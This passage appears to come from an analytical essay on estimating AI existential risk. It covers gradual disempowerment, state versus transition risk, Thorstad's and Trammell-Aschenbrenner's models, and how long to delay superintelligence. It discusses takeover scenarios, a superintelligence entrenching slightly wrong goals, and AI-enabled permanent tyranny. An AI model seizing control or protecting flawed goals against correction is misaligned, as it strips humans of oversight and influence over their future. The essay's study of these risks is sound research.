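Under her hypothesis, forecasters also have more room to disagree about which catastrophes count as caused by AI. For example, a war might destroy a civilisation that two decades of AI-driven unemployment and propaganda had weakened.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route that requires no collapse. They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas spread only if humans find them worth repeating. Laws and votes help keep these institutions serving people, but much of the protection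 comes from people being useful to them.

If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, that protection weakens. Companies that keep people involved in important decisions lose to competitors that don't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, just as governments that live on oil revenue can often ignore theirs. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies run largely by AI can pay for lobbying and persuasion that loosen the remaining rules. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humans permanently unable to influence their future, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

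Each step may be a sensible choice for the person who makes it, and no system has to rebel or deceive anyone along the way. Compounding a small yearly risk is the wrong calculation because there is no single dangerous moment to which a yearly probability could apply. The process moves gradually towards catastrophe, and more time adds to the risk only because nobody is acting to counter it.

One objection is that people would still own the companies and the machines. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can tell them to protect human interests, and the systems would warn them when they were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a tool can serve each user faithfully while competition among users produces a result none of them wanted. Ownership also depends on courts and police, which would be running on AI too. The reply is strongest for people who own little and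 less convincing for large shareholders and governments, who would have a motive to keep control and capable systems to help them. They would lose out too only if competition were strong enough to defeat even powerful, well-advised people.

Many countries already protect people for reasons other than their usefulness. They look after retired and severely disabled people who do no paid work, out of affection, principle and law. But retired people vote, and severely disabled people depend on relatives and carers whose work the economy still needs. No society has tried to protect everyone's interests when almost nobody's labour mattered, so these examples can't show whether affection and principle would be enough.

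The size of the risk depends mostly on when the lock-in happens. People could reverse an early loss of influence by changing the law, as they have done with monopolies and unelected rulers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if such a reversal becomes impossible before enough people notice where things are heading. A slow process gives people more warning than a sudden takeover, but also more time to become dependent on systems they would have to switch off.

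Some people might not consider gradual disempowerment a catastrophe. Someone who would accept a comfortable life in a world that AI systems managed well could think disempowerment almost inevitable and still report a low P(doom).

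## The argument that the danger is confined to one transition

Many people with a high P(doom) expect the danger from AI to be concentrated in one change, the arrival of superintelligence, with much less risk afterwards than there is today. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an online essay, compares accepting extinction risk to playing Russian roulette a hundred times. One commenter replied that success is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it should lead to a world in which nobody has to draw again.

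### State risks and transition risks

This reply relies on a distinction from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk lasts as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. An impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen, so there is always some reason to escape a state risk quickly. A transition risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general reason to hurry or postpone the transition.

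Nuclear weapons have posed both a one-time risk and a continuing one. Before the first test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It didn't, so the second explosion carried almost none of that risk. The risk of nuclear war, however, has continued for as long as the weapons have existed.

People who expect low risk after superintelligence think its arrival would resemble the first test. A system with good aims would have a reason to keep them, since almost any goal is easier to reach if it stays unchanged. It could also reduce other dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that it could help avoid war and counter new biological weapons. A powerful enough system could stop anyone from building a rival with bad aims.

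Someone who accepts this argument can put the risk from AI at 50% this century and close to zero for the thousand years after that. The concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave estimates of this kind, placing most of the danger before 2100 and very little after 2200.

### The time of perils

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a broader version of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), where AI is one of several new dangers. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand per century. He argues that humanity gained the power to destroy itself before it gained the wisdom to handle that power, and that the risk will fall if people survive long enough to become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils".

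David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave Carlsmith's argument a probability of 0.00002%, thinks that anyone who believes the present risk is high needs some such story. His paper *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and extinction ends all value. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, and adding up the value of all future centuries gives

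expected value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

The model also implies that halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long on average, because the same high risk returns every century.

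A time of perils changes this. The table uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the expected value of the future, measured in centuries like the present one, if the risk starts at 20% a century and later drops to a lower level.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 5 centuries | 35 | 330 | 3,279 |
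| 20 centuries | 5 | 15 | 119 |
| 50 centuries | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A long future requires the risk to fall soon and by a large amount. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should put a great deal of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

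His paper slightly overstates how easily the conditions are met. He writes that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. His formula gives 16 centuries. A value of 160 would require the risk to fall to 0.01%.

### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall.

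The first is Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that a world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, so it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is two-hundredfold. But this comparison covers only how much a government would care about preventing extinction. Unity would also remove the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons, and that could matter far more.

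The second is space settlement. People on Mars would survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but natural disasters make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six risk estimate. A superintelligent system that could take over the Earth would probably reach Mars too. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but founding them would take millennia, and at a risk of 20% a century humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving a single millennium. Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's argument about space in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, but shares his suspicion that humanity won't last without "a real game-changer".

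Thorstad considers the third reason, that richer societies will spend more on safety, one of the best arguments for a time of perils. It comes from an early version of the growth model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. He objects that in that version risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method of deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. And governments may spend too little on safety because each country would rather leave the cost to others.

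He sets aside a fourth possibility, that an AI system could end the dangerous period by taking control of civilisation and managing every other risk, saying only that the question is too large for the paper. Many people with a high P(doom) rely on this argument, and it could satisfy both of his conditions, because the change might come within decades and the control might be nearly complete. He identifies what they have to establish but doesn't refute their argument.

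They also don't need to be sure that the risk will fall. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. The expected future is then worth about 84 centuries, nearly all of it from the hopeful case. But the 10% needs a justification, because if the hopeful case had only one chance in a thousand, the expected future would be worth fewer than five centuries.

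### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for fifty years, then 0.5% a year for another fifty, and then zero. The total risk is 26%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts twenty-five years and the total risk is 14%. But the higher rate also begins twenty-five years sooner, so a government that looked only at the yearly risk would think that faster progress had made the world more dangerous.

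This works only if safety lies ahead. If the hazard rate never falls far enough for the total risk to level off, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So the second part of their model gives a reason for it to fall:

hazard rate = *c* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety, and *c* is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard if nothing else changes, but it also makes people richer. A rich person gains little from a bit more consumption and has a good life to lose, so a rich society is willing to give up more for safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and then fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

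The result depends on three assumptions. First, safety measures must be effective enough (*β* > *α* in the formula) that a society spending all its new wealth on safety could reduce the hazard without becoming poorer. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly as people get richer. If it falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain in the end even with the best policy. Third, governments must choose policy optimally, though they don't have to care much about the distant future.

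In the paper's simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, the hazard rate would immediately rise by 22%, but that chance would increase by about 0.7 percentage points.

With the simulation's values, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. This time of perils lasts for centuries, much longer than the quick passage that people expect from superintelligence.

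Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the newer model answers Thorstad's criticism. It does make technology the source of the danger, but Thorstad's objection about governments remains. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling, and its calculations use hazard rates that rise with consumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that supports this objection. Suppose safety policy improves at a fixed pace, however fast technology moves. Speeding up technology can then make catastrophe certain when the risk would otherwise have levelled off, because the dangers arrive before the policies do. A reader quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that the case for speed holds if the risk is low now but would rise to a very high peak with AGI. A high peak doesn't refute the model, because the model still favours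 getting through the peak faster. But if people could use the time before the peak to lower it, the model leaves out the main benefit of going slowly.

The model also assumes that all technology speeds up together. It doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safer, since defences against engineered diseases, for example, might not keep pace. Some readers have overlooked this limit. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, concluded that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" and that people have to outrun it. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, said that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

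### When the danger comes from the change itself

A reader of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, imagined growth stopping for a thousand years. The draft's model treats technology as a state risk, so the yearly risk would stay the same and keep adding up. The reader was thinking of a transition risk and expected the yearly risk to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous.

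The later paper covers both. When the danger comes from developing new technology, the effect of speed depends on whether running dangerous experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another. If the risk is the same either way, speed makes no difference. But if doubling the pace of progress makes each year four times as dangerous and the transition half as long, the total risk doubles. The yearly danger could rise that much if people no longer had time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

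In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage that 2PM quotes, this rate is always above zero if there is any state risk. But a rate above zero could still be far below the present pace of AI development.

### Whether success would be final

The argument for lasting safety assumes that an aligned superintelligence will stay aligned. The system may have a reason to protect its goals, but if they were slightly wrong from the start, it would protect the error too. Even good goals might not persist when the system faces an unfamiliar situation or designs a successor.

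If each new generation of systems had a 1% chance of going fatally wrong, the total risk would pass 50% after 69 generations. If the first carried a 10% risk but each system made its successor ten times safer, the total across all generations would be about 11%. So alignment doesn't have to be perfect, but the systems have to get better at it at least as fast as the problem gets harder. An aligned system could also decline to build a successor until it was confident of the result, which competing companies find hard to do.

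Small remaining risks matter much more for the distant future than for P(doom). A safe order with a 0.01% chance of failing each year would have a 1% chance of failing within a century and a 63% chance within ten thousand years. A person could reasonably ignore the 1% chance when estimating the risk by 2100, but it would be a mistake to call such an order permanent.

The case for safety is weaker if several powers have such systems. Even if each system faithfully obeyed its own government, the governments could still go to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence, similar to nuclear deterrence, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its projects. This might prevent a reckless race, but people would have to keep maintaining it. If deterrence had a 1% chance of breaking down disastrously each year, the chance of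 such a breakdown within a century would be about 63%, and the transition would have replaced one state risk with another.

A single power could avoid that problem, but it might use its control badly. A superintelligence could detect every dissident with the same abilities that would let it detect every secret weapons laboratory. Ord describes a "world in chains", which Faster, Please! summarises as a global totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. If permanent, such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe even if it prevented all later ones.

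Someone who expects a single lasting order should therefore include permanent tyranny in the risk of the transition. If there is a 20% chance that superintelligence destroys or disempowers humanity, and a 15% chance that a permanent tyranny follows if it doesn't, the total risk is 32%. Leaving out the tyranny would make the period after the transition look safe because one of the worst outcomes had already happened.

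### What delay does to the total risk

Delay gives researchers time to make the transition safer, but it leaves people exposed to other dangers that a successful superintelligence might end. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the two. In a simple version, the transition risk is *P*, research removes a fraction *s* of it each year, and other existential dangers add a yearly risk *m* that success would end. Waiting another year lowers the total risk if

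*s* × *P* > *m* × (1 − *P*)

The right-hand side includes 1 − *P* because waiting loses the protection of superintelligence only if the transition would have gone well. The table shows the best delay when the transition risk starts at 20% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year.

| Yearly risk that success would end | Best delay | Total risk with that delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 6.4% |
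| 0.5% | 16 years | 16.0% |
| 1% | 4 years | 19.7% |
| 2% | None | 20% |

These figures depend heavily on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. The commenter who said that success is not another draw from the urn thought the risk of literal extinction from anything else was vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, and so favoured pausing AI for decades. The table also assumes that success would end all the other dangers. If it ended only half of a 1% yearly risk, the avoidable risk from each year of waiting would be 0.5%, as in the 0.5% row, and the best delay would be 16 years instead of 4. If research made no progress, waiting would have no benefit.

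Bostrom (2026) concludes that much less delay is justified, because he considers only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average and might live about 1,400 more if superintelligence could stop ageing. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

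For those people, the harm from waiting is mostly ordinary death, at roughly 2.5% a year. With the same 20% transition risk and 5% yearly progress, launching at once would be best for them under Bostrom's simplest model. If the aim were instead to minimise existential risk, with a background danger of 0.1% a year, the best choice would be to wait 46 years. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the timing that minimises existential risk for future work. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, he had earlier judged the danger of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI.

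The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the position in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation behind the 97% threshold would also approve of killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. It treats lives as interchangeable and gives no extra weight to the survival of humanity. However, for many of the values Bostrom tries, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

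AI can also pose a state risk during the transition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything. Every month a dangerous model is in use adds to the risk, as does every step to a stronger model, so slowing down adds months of risk without reducing the number of steps.

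At full speed, Gan's scenario takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Suppose half of the summed hazard comes from the months and half from the steps. Taking twice as long with no improvement in safety would raise the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. The slower course would be safer only if research done in the extra time reduced its summed hazard by more than a third.

Gan therefore studies a delay in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Because its computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can repeat that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. In the scenario, a delay of no more than a year lowers the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

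The 8% depends on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured its productivity. In the same scenario, a policy can keep the monthly risk below Gan's chosen limit with a delay of at most one year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as his central estimate. The one-year limit represents a company's lead over a rival. If a careful company waited longer and a careless one overtook it, the delay could increase the transition risk it was meant to reduce. An agreement that slowed both companies would avoid this problem, but they would still need to use the time for safety research.
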